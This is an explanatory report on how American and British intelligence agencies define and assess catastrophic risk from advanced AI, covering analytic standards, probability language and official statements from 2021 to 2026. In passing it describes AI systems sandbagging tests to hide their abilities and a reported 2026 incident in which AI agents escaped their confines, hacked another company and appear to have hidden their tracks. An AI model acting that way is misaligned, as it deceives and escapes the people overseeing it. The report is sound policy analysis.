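# Catastrophic AI risk as a national security problem: how intelligence agencies assess advanced AI

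## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and when is it a national security threat?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that falls short of ending humanity but overwhelms a country's or the world's ability to respond. Nuclear war and severe pandemics are familiar examples. Some intelligence and security services now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another possible source of such harm. In 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly about AI systems that might escape human control, and American agencies give AI its own heading in their yearly survey of threats. These services spend most of their effort on hostile states, terrorists and spies, and have largely fitted AI into the categories they built for that work.

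Two statements from 2026 show how much official views of AI risk can differ from views inside the AI industry. In March the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), eighteen agencies that collect and analyse information on threats, published its annual threat assessment. A threat assessment is an agency's judgement of who or what could cause harm, how, and how likely it is over a stated period. About one of the document's more than thirty pages covers AI, and most of that page concerns military uses, computer chips and competition with China. The agencies also wrote that humans must "maintain control of the machines". Six months later Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human goals, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly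 slumbers*, reported his estimate alongside an appeal from more than 1,300 computer scientists for the industry to slow down.

The two are less contradictory than they look, because the agencies were writing about threats "primarily during the next year" and Hubinger about the next ten years. The agencies also offered policymakers further information in a classified setting, so one public page is weak evidence of what they believe in private. AI scientists also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the danger of an AI takeover and worries more about a few companies controlling the technology, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Some of the remaining difference arises because officials and AI researchers use words such as "threat" and "superintelligence" differently.

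### The basic terms

The US Congress put two of the terms into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (GovInfo). A report by the research organisation RAND, written in response to the Act, describes global catastrophic risk as covering events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale" (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

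In the AI debate, existential risk usually has a wider meaning than the one Congress chose. It also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, as in some feared AI outcomes where people survive but can never again govern themselves. Existential risks differ from catastrophic ones in that recovery is impossible. A cyberattack that left a large country without electricity and clean water for months could kill a great many people, but it would be catastrophic rather than existential because the survivors could rebuild.

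AI could cause such harm in two broad ways, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, said in October 2026 that the agency had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack (LBC, *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). Loss of control is when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot easily regain control of them.

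Loss of control can be passive or active. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper chamber, took this distinction from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which thirty countries commissioned. In the passive form, people stop exercising proper oversight because they trust the AI system too much, its decisions come too fast to check, or competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. In the active form, the system itself undermines control, for instance by performing badly on a test so that its testers underestimate what it can do. Someone may design a system to behave that way, or it may do so through misalignment, the term for AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend or value.

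Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Current examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's leading models. A rule written for "frontier models" therefore covers different systems from year to year as the technology advances.

Superintelligence is the term most likely to mislead. In technical writing it means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and the Lords researchers called it hypothetical in their briefing for a debate in January 2026. The US government has since begun to call AI in general "super intelligence", according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). An American official who speaks of a "super intelligence race" may therefore mean products already on sale, and the phrase alone doesn't show that the government expects machines to outthink people.

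### What counts as national security

National security is, at its core, the protection of a state against attack, espionage and sabotage. Officials use the phrase much more broadly. The American assessment of March 2026 covers migration, Arctic shipping and synthetic opioids, which killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025. McCallum told the British public to think of a flicker in the power grid, or of a toxic post on social media. If all of this counts as national security, AI does too, and readers learn rather little from the label. The American agencies seem to have recognized this problem, because they cautioned in their foreword against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us".

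A danger can qualify as a national security threat because of its source, when a hostile state or group is behind it, or because of the size of the damage, whoever or whatever caused it. Congress took the second approach when it defined a "catastrophic incident", a term that PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* summarises as a natural or human-caused disaster with very large casualties, damage or disruption. Such an incident may interrupt government operations and emergency services so badly that, in the statute's words, "national security could be threatened". An earthquake could meet that test, and so could an AI accident that involved no enemy.

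### Threat, hazard and vulnerability

Intelligence agencies mostly use the first approach, and their idea of a threat reflects this. In the strict sense, a threat is an actor with both the capability and the intent to do harm. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes part of its job as early warning of changes to "adversary intent and capabilities". McCallum pointed out that for 25 years many terrorists have badly wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have not found them easy to get, so they lacked the capability. Analysts do not worry much about an ally with nuclear weapons, because it has no intent to do harm.

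A hazard is a source of harm with no intent behind it, such as a pandemic or a storm. The glossary of PNNL, an American national laboratory, also counts dam failures and industrial accidents as hazards. According to Safari Books Online's *Appendix E Glossary*, the US Department of Homeland Security uses the term "accidental hazard" for harm that comes from "negligence, error, or unintended failure".

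A vulnerability is a weakness, such as an unlocked door or a known flaw in software, that leaves something open to harm. It leads to harm only when someone exploits it or a hazard strikes it.

Official uses of "threat" and "hazard" overlap. FEMA's *Definitions* page quotes a Homeland Security definition of "threat" that includes natural occurrences, and another page from the US emergency management agency counts terrorist attacks as hazards. An emergency planner who calls AI a threat may not be making a claim about anyone's intentions, whereas an intelligence analyst who uses the word usually has an adversary in mind.

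AI can come under any of the three headings, and the same model may come under all of them at once.

The easiest case for an intelligence agency is a threat actor using AI, where the AI adds to the actor's capability and the intent stays human. Analysts call this added capability uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than with the tools they already had. McCallum used the word for his worry that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain abilities they now lack. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, made a similar point about hacking when he said that AI "amplifies" risks that are not new. In this view, AI is a threat amplifier, which makes existing threats faster, cheaper or larger without being a separate threat actor. The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, argues that American agencies see AI in general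 this way, and that they are basically right.

According to Frudd, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Iranian regime had used the company's models to track US Navy ships in the Middle East. This is evidence that a hostile state has used the models, but it doesn't show how much they helped, since a government with a navy and an intelligence service could already track ships.

AI is a hazard when it does damage that nobody wanted. For example, software that manages a power grid might misread its sensors and cut off a hospital. An incident in the summer of 2026 is harder to classify. AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped their confines at OpenAI and hacked into another company's library of AI tools. Sanger and Volz write that the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. The incident resembles an industrial accident because no hostile government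 sent the agents, but an investigator would expect an adversary to break in and cover its tracks as they did.

McCallum's wording on this point has changed. In October 2025 he said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could cause it anyway, which describes a hazard. A year later he separated misuse by human adversaries from "the potential risks posed by AI itself", and said there is no historical precedent for "facing an actor which is smarter than we are". "Actor" is a term used for threats. One speech does not establish a settled doctrine, but his choice of word shows where the distinction between hazards and threats becomes hard to apply.

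AI is a vulnerability when people depend on a system that an outsider could steal, corrupt or switch off. It can also expose vulnerabilities elsewhere. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States and protects government communications, warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. The agency later said that it saw no immediate and widespread threat to those systems, according to Nation.Cymru's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*. Strictly speaking, the NSA was describing a vulnerability, because AI had helped to find a weakness in the encryption that an attacker would still have to exploit.

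### Who does what

Collection and analysis agencies gather information, much of it secret, and write judgements for decision-makers. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the eighteen organizations of the intelligence community. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Director's office, prepares the annual assessment with those organizations. Britain's best-known collection agencies are MI6, which works abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications.

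Domestic security services investigate and disrupt threats at home. In the UK this is the job of MI5, which is also a counterintelligence agency (Council on Foreign Relations, *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, 2026). In October 2026 MI5's head, McCallum, announced that it would have an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. MI5 still spends much of its time on human adversaries. In the same speech, McCallum reported a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) names Russia, Iran and China among these states.

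Cyber agencies defend networks and help the victims of attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The centre believed about 75 percent of them had links to states, its chief executive said in a lecture covered by RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

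AI testing institutes examine the models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute looks for dangerous abilities and for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and it develops and funds methods of preventing both. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". A sound judgement about misuse needs both a tester, who can establish what a model is able to do in a laboratory, and an intelligence agency, which can assess whether a particular group wants to use it that way. The United States has blurred this division. TVW reports that developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and Sanger and Volz note that it leaves out open-source models, which anyone can adapt.

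Legislative committees oversee the agencies, question officials and write the laws that tell agencies what to report. Congress requires by law both the annual threat assessment and a separate report on catastrophic and existential risk. It assigned the second report to the Secretary of Homeland Security and asked for estimates covering the next thirty years. PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required* lists four committees that receive the report, which do not include the Senate or House intelligence committees. Congress meant the report to cover technology, since GovInfo's pre-passage text of the bill lists "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies beside asteroids and supervolcanoes. American law therefore assigns the study of human extinction to emergency management. For AI policy as a whole, Sanger and Volz found no single committee well placed to lead.

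Policymakers, meaning presidents, ministers and their staff, decide what to do. They read intelligence, but they also answer to voters, listen to companies and have their own opinions. President Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in December that he was concerned about it. These remarks are not intelligence judgements, and they do not show what either country's agencies have concluded. Committee reports, in which politicians weigh testimony and make recommendations, also present the committee's own view, even when they quote an intelligence agency at length.

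Speeches by agency heads are harder to classify. Three days after Narayan's remark, Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, told a conference in Qatar that her service was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) pointed out that she did not predict extinction. Her words carry the authority of a service that sees secret material, and they are good evidence of what it is working on. They are weaker evidence of how likely it thinks these risks are, because she gave no probability or date. She also used the speech to argue for international safeguards, which is a policy position.

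As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton is responsible for the agencies' analysis, but he also leads the president's Super Intelligence Force. In October 2026, after prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in the company's office, he said the affair showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". His statement combines a security threat with a policy goal, and readers have to separate the two. Intelligence agencies can assess whether AI companies are being spied on, but it is up to policymakers to decide whether the country should try to win a race.

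## How do intelligence analysts assess a threat from AI?

Intelligence analysts start with the same standard method for judging a threat from AI as they use for a terrorist group or a missile programme. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued for the whole intelligence community. British analysts follow standards from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a senior official who leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the UK government's *Joint Intelligence Organisation* page.

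The American and British rules are very similar. To see how an analyst would use them, suppose a minister asks whether a particular terrorist group will use a commercial AI model to cut off a city's water.

### The question and the sources

The minister's question has no end date, so nobody could show that a "yes" was wrong. PHIA (2025) tells analysts to make judgements that evidence could contradict, each with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. The analyst might therefore ask whether the group will, within twelve months, use an AI model in an attack that leaves a city of 100,000 people without running water for a day. "AI is a growing threat" would fail PHIA's test, because almost any events would be consistent with it.

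The analyst then gathers relevant information, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports, police files and published research. ODNI wants analysts to describe how good each source is, including how old its information is, what access it has to the facts and any motive it has to mislead. *Threat Levels*, MI5's public guide to its terrorism warnings, cautions that specific and reliable information about a threat is rare, and that intelligence is likely to reveal only part of the picture.

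Analysts fill some of the gaps with assumptions. Under both countries' rules, they should keep these separate from the evidence. In the water case, the analyst may know that the group has paid for access to an AI model and assume that the model would help the group hack. If the whole judgement depends on that assumption, the analyst should write it down and explain what follows if it is wrong.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

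Analysts using MI5's guide judge capability by the methods a group might use and the possible scale of an attack, and intent by the group's aims and the targets it would consider. Opportunity depends on the target, since a skilled and determined group that wants to attack a water company will still fail if it can't reach the pumps. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains how British officials score malicious risks for the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious dangers to the country. They combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into a single likelihood score.

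AI affects capability and opportunity more than intent, although a group might start planning an attack it had previously dismissed as too difficult.

The analyst also has to consider other explanations for the evidence. If the group's malicious software suddenly improves, AI may be the reason, but the group might also have a new recruit, help from a hostile state or code bought from criminals. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), published by the CIA, sets out the best-known technique for weighing such explanations, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, and marks in each cell whether the two are consistent. The group's subscription to an AI model is consistent with all four explanations, so it does little to help the analyst choose between them.

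The technique makes analysts look at all the evidence and all the hypotheses together. The National Academies note the objection that it gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. An analyst could therefore fill in the table correctly and still take an unlikely explanation too seriously.

### Probability and confidence

Ordinary words are a poor way to express probability. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes an analyst who had written that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week". The analyst meant a 30 percent chance. A colleague who had helped write the article thought the chance was 80 percent, and both believed they agreed until someone asked for numbers.

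Agencies now use estimative language, which assigns each term a range of probabilities. The table gives the American ranges from ODNI and the British ranges from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
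| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

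The scales differ enough to cause confusion between allies. American analysts would call an event with a 42 percent chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility".

Analysts do not always keep to these lists. Dhami (2018) found that they used a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty, sometimes with meanings that differed from the official ones. Politicians have no such list, and agency heads often set theirs aside in speeches. The chief of MI6 spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, but "potentially" is on neither scale. It is no clearer than "possible", which Heuer warned can mean anything from 1 to 99 percent.

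Confidence is separate from probability and describes how solid the basis for a judgement is. Someone tossing a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a secret laboratory might also put the chance that it has built a powerful AI model at 50 percent, but with low confidence, because one good report could change the estimate a lot. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The changeability of AI will often count against a high rating, since new models arrive every few months.

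American analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We judge with high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rule, because a reader may take "high confidence" to mean that the attack is nearly certain. The rules on confidence stem partly from the flawed American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, which, according to the National Intelligence University, used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty.

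### Indicators and warning

The analyst finishes by naming indicators, which are observable events that would change the judgement. In the water case, the probability should rise if members of the group start sharing attack code that an AI model wrote, or if a developer releases a model that anyone can download and modify and that has strong hacking skills. It should fall if the water company disconnects its pumps from the internet.

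Choosing indicators in advance helps because people are slow to revise an estimate once they have one, which psychologists call anchoring. Heuer describes an experiment in which students estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are in Africa. Students who started from an arbitrary figure of 10 percent gave an average answer of 25 percent, while those who started from 65 percent gave an average of 45. An analyst who takes over last year's judgement about AI has a similar starting point, and the models' capabilities may have changed a great deal since then.

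### Why three "likely" steps do not make a likely attack

Analysts often present a threat as a series of steps. In the water case, the group has to get a model to help despite its safeguards, use that help to enter the company's network, and shut off the supply before engineers can stop it. Suppose the analyst judges each step "likely", which on the British scale means 55 to 75 percent. Suppose too that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds of the next. The probability that all three succeed is the product of the three probabilities:

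- Low end: 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.17
- High end: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

The whole attack therefore has a probability of about 17 to 42 percent. A British analyst would call the low end "highly unlikely" and the high end a "realistic possibility", which is still below "likely".

Heuer explains that people tend to average the probabilities in a scenario when they should multiply them. A reader told that an attack requires three "likely" steps will probably conclude that the attack is likely too. In Heuer's example, three events with a 70 percent chance each have a joint probability of 34 percent, but a reader who averages them gets 70 percent. Adding a fourth event at 70 percent lowers the joint probability to 24 percent. But the extra detail may make the scenario more convincing, so long and vivid accounts of how an AI disaster would unfold warrant caution.

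This result assumes that the steps are independent. A group clever enough to get past a model's safeguards is probably better than most at breaking into networks, which would make the true probability higher than simple multiplication gives. The analyst should instead estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiply those estimates. Even then, the attack can't be more probable than its least probable step.

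The number of attempts also matters. If ten groups each had a separate 17 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 84 percent. An AI model that leads many more groups to try could therefore increase the danger even if each attempt would probably fail.

### What AI does to the method

Intelligence agencies developed to watch foreign governments and armed groups. Private companies hold much of the most important information about AI, and for American agencies, many of those companies are domestic. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, made the first point in testimony that appears in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). He compared AI with the threat from al-Qaeda before 2001, which also did not fit the government's existing categories.

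American law limits what foreign-intelligence agencies can do at home. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of their most valuable powers, covers the communications of foreigners overseas. It contributes to more than 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the House Intelligence Committee. The agencies might use it to discover a foreign plan to steal an American company's AI model, but they can't use it to target the company's American staff to find out what the model can do. Terrorism has a similar divide. Congress set up the National Counterterrorism Center to bring together intelligence on terrorist threats but left purely domestic terrorism to the FBI, which would handle the case of an American who planned an attack alone with an American chatbot.

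The agencies therefore depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them. An analyst has to treat a company like any other source with its own interests, since it may exaggerate a model's power in order to impress investors, or play down a danger to avoid regulation.

Intent is often harder to detect than capability. The House committee points out that homegrown extremists can prepare attacks through lawful purchases that give little warning, and a chatbot subscription is very unlikely to raise suspicion. In an AI accident, nobody intends harm, so there are no plotters' messages for an agency to intercept.

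British officials use a different method for accidents and natural disasters. They estimate the likelihood as a percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis, without scoring intent. For one edition of the risk register, they assessed these risks over the next five years but malicious ones over only the next two, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Officials may therefore use different evidence and consider a longer period if they class an AI danger as an accident rather than an attack.

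Catastrophic AI attacks also have no base rate, a figure for how common something is before specific evidence comes in. Heuer shows why analysts need one with a puzzle from the Vietnam War. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him. Tests show that he identifies aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. In 100 encounters, he would mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese aircraft for Cambodian ones and correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian aircraft. Only 12 of his 29 "Cambodian" reports would be right, or 41 percent, though most people put the chance that he is right at 80 percent.

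An analyst who receives a report of a catastrophic AI plot has no equivalent of the 85 percent, because there are no past cases to count. Ordinary AI-assisted crime can supply some figures, but it is doubtful how far they apply to a much larger attack. The analyst has to rely on judgement, and people tend to think an event more probable when they can easily imagine it. Heuer notes that the break-up of the Soviet Union was hard to imagine because nothing in the previous fifty years resembled it. He also reports that CIA analysts who worked through an unlikely scenario in detail usually took it a little more seriously afterwards. Agencies could therefore underestimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe because they have never seen one, while people who regularly write about such catastrophes could overestimate it.

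Tests of AI models make up for some of the missing evidence. A tester can ask a model to attack a copy of a water company's software and learn within days whether it can do so, which an informant inside a terrorist group might never find out. But the test will understate the model's ability if the testers give poor instructions or leave on safeguards that a determined group would remove, or if the model deliberately performs badly. It will overstate that ability if the model saw the answers during training, or if the copy lacks the alarms and watchful engineers of a real water company. Even an accurate test doesn't show whether a particular group could use the model.

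### One year at a time, and mostly in secret

The American agencies' annual threat assessment mainly covers the coming year, and the period chosen greatly affects how serious a risk appears. Heuer gives the example of an event with a 5 percent chance of happening in any month, and adds up the months to get a 60 percent chance over a year. The exact figure is 46 percent if the months are independent, but he is right that a danger that looks negligible this month may deserve a contingency plan for the year.

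The same arithmetic applies to the warnings from AI researchers. A 10 percent chance of mass extinction over a decade, slightly below Evan Hubinger's estimate, is about 1 percent a year if the risk is the same every year. If the risk grows as the models improve, it would be lower in the first year. An American analyst who agreed with that estimate could therefore call the risk for the coming year "remote".

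The agencies make longer-term forecasts about things they can count. In the March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The assessment's page on AI contains no comparable forecast and none of the likelihood terms in Directive 203, although "almost certainly" and "probably" appear often elsewhere in the document. The assessment used information available on 14 March, so a model released in April could not be covered until the next edition.

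The public sees only part of what the agencies write. Britain publishes its terrorism threat level as a single word, such as "substantial", meaning an attack is likely. Security practitioners and the police also receive the detailed assessments behind it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Threat levels* (2006). The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is likewise the external version of a longer assessment. BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes that assessment as classified in *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The House committee says that agencies often have to conceal the plots they stop, and that they classify too much in general. If no AI-assisted plot has become public, that is only weak evidence that none has existed.

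Secrecy does not show that classified judgements are more alarming than published ones. Classified papers could most easily change public understanding of questions that spies are good at answering, such as whether a terrorist group is seriously trying to use AI or how advanced a foreign laboratory's work is. They may also contain test results that companies shared in confidence. They are less likely to settle whether people could keep control of a system more intelligent than themselves, because AI researchers with full access to their own models still disagree about that.

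## What has the US intelligence community said about advanced AI?

American intelligence agencies have discussed the dangers of AI in public documents ranging from a twenty-year forecast to a technical warning for companies. Their directors have also discussed them in testimony, speeches and interviews, often in stronger terms than their analysts have used in print.

### "Runaway AI" in 2021

In April 2021 the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, part of a series it had produced every four years since 1997 to help each new administration think about the next two decades. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* explains that the report was meant to prepare readers for "an array of possible futures", not to offer a specific prediction. The council expected an "increasingly leaderless and unstable world", as Bloomberg News' *U.S. Spy Agencies Warn of Threats From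 Digital Currency to AI* (2021) summarized it, with AI, digital currencies and climate change among the causes.

*Global Trends 2040* has a short passage on existential threats, which it describes as threats "that could damage life on a global scale". Its examples of dangers that people might create are "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". Runaway AI is another name for loss of control, so the US intelligence community has discussed AI as an existential threat at least once.

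The Council said little about runaway AI. Its description of such events is looser than the definition Congress chose a year later, because a pandemic that most people survived could also "damage life on a global scale". The Council called these events low-probability but gave no figure. It put nuclear war in the same group, so readers can't tell whether it thought runaway AI was as likely as nuclear war or far less likely. It gave only general advice, that governments should develop strategies for surviving such shocks, and said technology could help prevent them as well as cause them.

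The next edition was due in 2025, but Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, scrapped it and closed the Strategic Futures Group, the office that wrote the series. In a fact sheet that August, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and said a draft of the new edition broke professional analytic standards. Former officials instead told *The New York Times* that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

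Whoever is right, the agencies lost the regular publication in which they had looked far enough ahead to mention runaway AI. The abandoned draft might change this account if it contained more on the subject than the 2021 edition did.

### The AI page of the 2026 assessment

The annual threat assessment is now the agencies' main regular public statement. When the 2026 edition came out in March, Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI as a major subtheme. The headline is a little stronger than the assessment itself. The agencies listed their "top concerns" for the American homeland as organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI comes later, in a chapter called "Technological Challenges" that also covers quantum computing.

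The U.S. Intelligence Community called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", and most of what follows is about the advantages of being ahead in it. The agencies wrote that leadership gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and that progress elsewhere is challenging its economic competitiveness and national security advantages. The main danger here is that the country might lose its lead, which would be harmful even if nobody attacked it, whereas an analyst assessing a terrorist group looks at what the group might do to people.

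China is the only rival the agencies named on this page. They judged it "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, but did not estimate its chances of doing so. They credited it with a large pool of skilled people, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad.

The agencies also explained that advanced computer chips matter because the largest AI models need them for training and only a few regions of the world can design and make them. In the chapter on Asia, they warned that a conflict between China and Taiwan could disrupt American access to semiconductor technology, though they did not think that Chinese leaders currently plan to invade in 2027. The pages on Taiwan contain more concrete detail than the AI page about how AI could be connected to a major international crisis.

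The agencies wrote that AI had already influenced targeting, the choice of what to attack, in recent conflicts, but they did not say which conflicts or whose forces. They added that AI could help design weapons, support cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. In a separate chapter on warfare, they predicted that drones, commercial satellite images and AI would together put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. This is an example of AI as a threat amplifier, since armies have always wanted to find their targets quickly.

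Two sentences concern human control. In the first, the agencies called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". This covers both of the broad dangers in the AI debate, since "control of the machines" suggests concern about loss of control and "how AI is used" is about misuse. The agencies did not elaborate on the point, which directly follows a remark about worldwide interest in generative AI (AI that produces text, images and sound).

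The second sentence ends the passage on military and intelligence uses. The agencies wrote that these applications carry risks that need "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before they are widely deployed. In this context, "AI autonomy" most naturally means something like a drone that selects its own target, or an analytical tool whose conclusions nobody checks. It could also cover a far more capable system that resists its operators, but nothing on the page suggests that meaning.

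Both sentences are advice rather than threat judgements. The agencies did not say which systems might escape control, how or when that might happen, or how likely it is. The advice is apparently meant for the United States as well as others, since US military and intelligence agencies are among those deploying AI.

### What the other chapters leave out

The chapter on cyber threats never mentions AI. The agencies named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. They observed that these criminals were starting to attack faster and more often. AI could plausibly contribute to this change, but the agencies did not cite it as a cause.

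AI is also missing from the pages on weapons of mass destruction. The agencies said there that other technologies, including synthetic biology and genomic editing, could lead to new biological threats or to the accidental release of a pathogen. They thus discussed both accidents and technology that makes biological weapons easier to develop, but did not mention AI in connection with either. The section on terrorism describes online recruitment and propaganda at length, again without mentioning AI.

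The agencies may have left this out because they lacked evidence firm enough to publish, or they may have kept the evidence for the classified version. The omission may also be accidental, if specialists on each subject wrote their own chapters and left AI to the technology section. The public text doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't establish that the agencies looked for AI-assisted weapons and found nothing.

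In March 2026, the US intelligence agencies used the phrase "existential threat" once, to describe the danger that Russia's nuclear threats and its use of certain missiles in Ukraine could turn a regional war into one that threatens the United States. The agencies are therefore willing to use such language in public, but they did not apply the phrase to AI.

The assessment contains surprisingly little about disinformation. The agencies listed it among Russia's methods for harming opponents without open war, but did not connect it with AI. They noted that generative models can produce "realistic video and audio", and cited this as a reason for the public's interest in the technology. Members of Congress were more worried. Representative Josh Gottheimer told a House hearing in July that AI "super charges" foreign influence campaigns, because one adversary can now produce fake voices, fake videos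 and millions of fake messages.

### Gabbard's testimony

Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Her opening statement, which ODNI (2026) submitted to the committee, goes further on AI than the written assessment in two places.

Gabbard said that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" by making both attackers and defenders faster and more effective. "Likely" is a term from the official probability scale, but she did not say how much acceleration she expected or by when, so her prediction would be hard to disprove. Her one example was from August 2025, when hackers used an AI tool to steal data and demand money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries. The case is good evidence that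 criminals find AI useful, but weaker evidence that it makes them more capable, because she did not say what the same hackers could have done without it.

Gabbard also said it would be critical for people to stay in control of "the machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". In this sentence, the machines themselves do the harm, not a foreign government or terrorist group. This is much closer to what AI researchers mean by loss of control than anything in the written assessment. But "may" is not a term on the probability scale, and she did not describe how machines could do this.

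It is hard to know how much weight to give her wording. Gabbard told the senators that her briefing represented the intelligence community's assessment, so it was more than a personal opinion. But the written version, which the National Intelligence Council had worked on with every agency, contains no such phrase. The agencies may not have agreed to anything so strong, or a speechwriter may simply have restated "maintain control of the machines" more dramatically.

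She also said that widespread adoption of AI "poses risks" even if China overtakes the United States. The sentence would make more sense with a "not" in it, and one may have been left out. Either version means that some of the danger comes from using AI at all, whichever country is ahead. The written page emphasizes leadership, which leaves much less room for that idea.

### "Digital nuclear weapons"

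At an Amazon Web Services summit on 30 June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that one could fairly describe the capabilities of frontier AI models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". This wording comes from the CIA's prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* quotes him using nearly the same words at the event.

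Ratcliffe said the comparison came up in conversations with the president's national security and economic advisers. He did not present it as a finding by CIA analysts, and he did not specify how AI resembles nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can kill millions of people in a day, and AI would be a catastrophic risk if it resembled them in that way. They also give the countries that own them enormous influence over the countries that don't, and a similar influence from AI would make it worth competing for.

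The rest of the speech fits the second meaning better. He said that "the Nation that best harnesses the power of technology will determine the global future", and that he had put emerging technologies alongside China as the CIA's top priority. He concluded that the agency should adopt AI faster. Buying major new technology used to take the CIA up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. He wanted most purchases finished within six months, and reported nearly 400 purchases in half a year.

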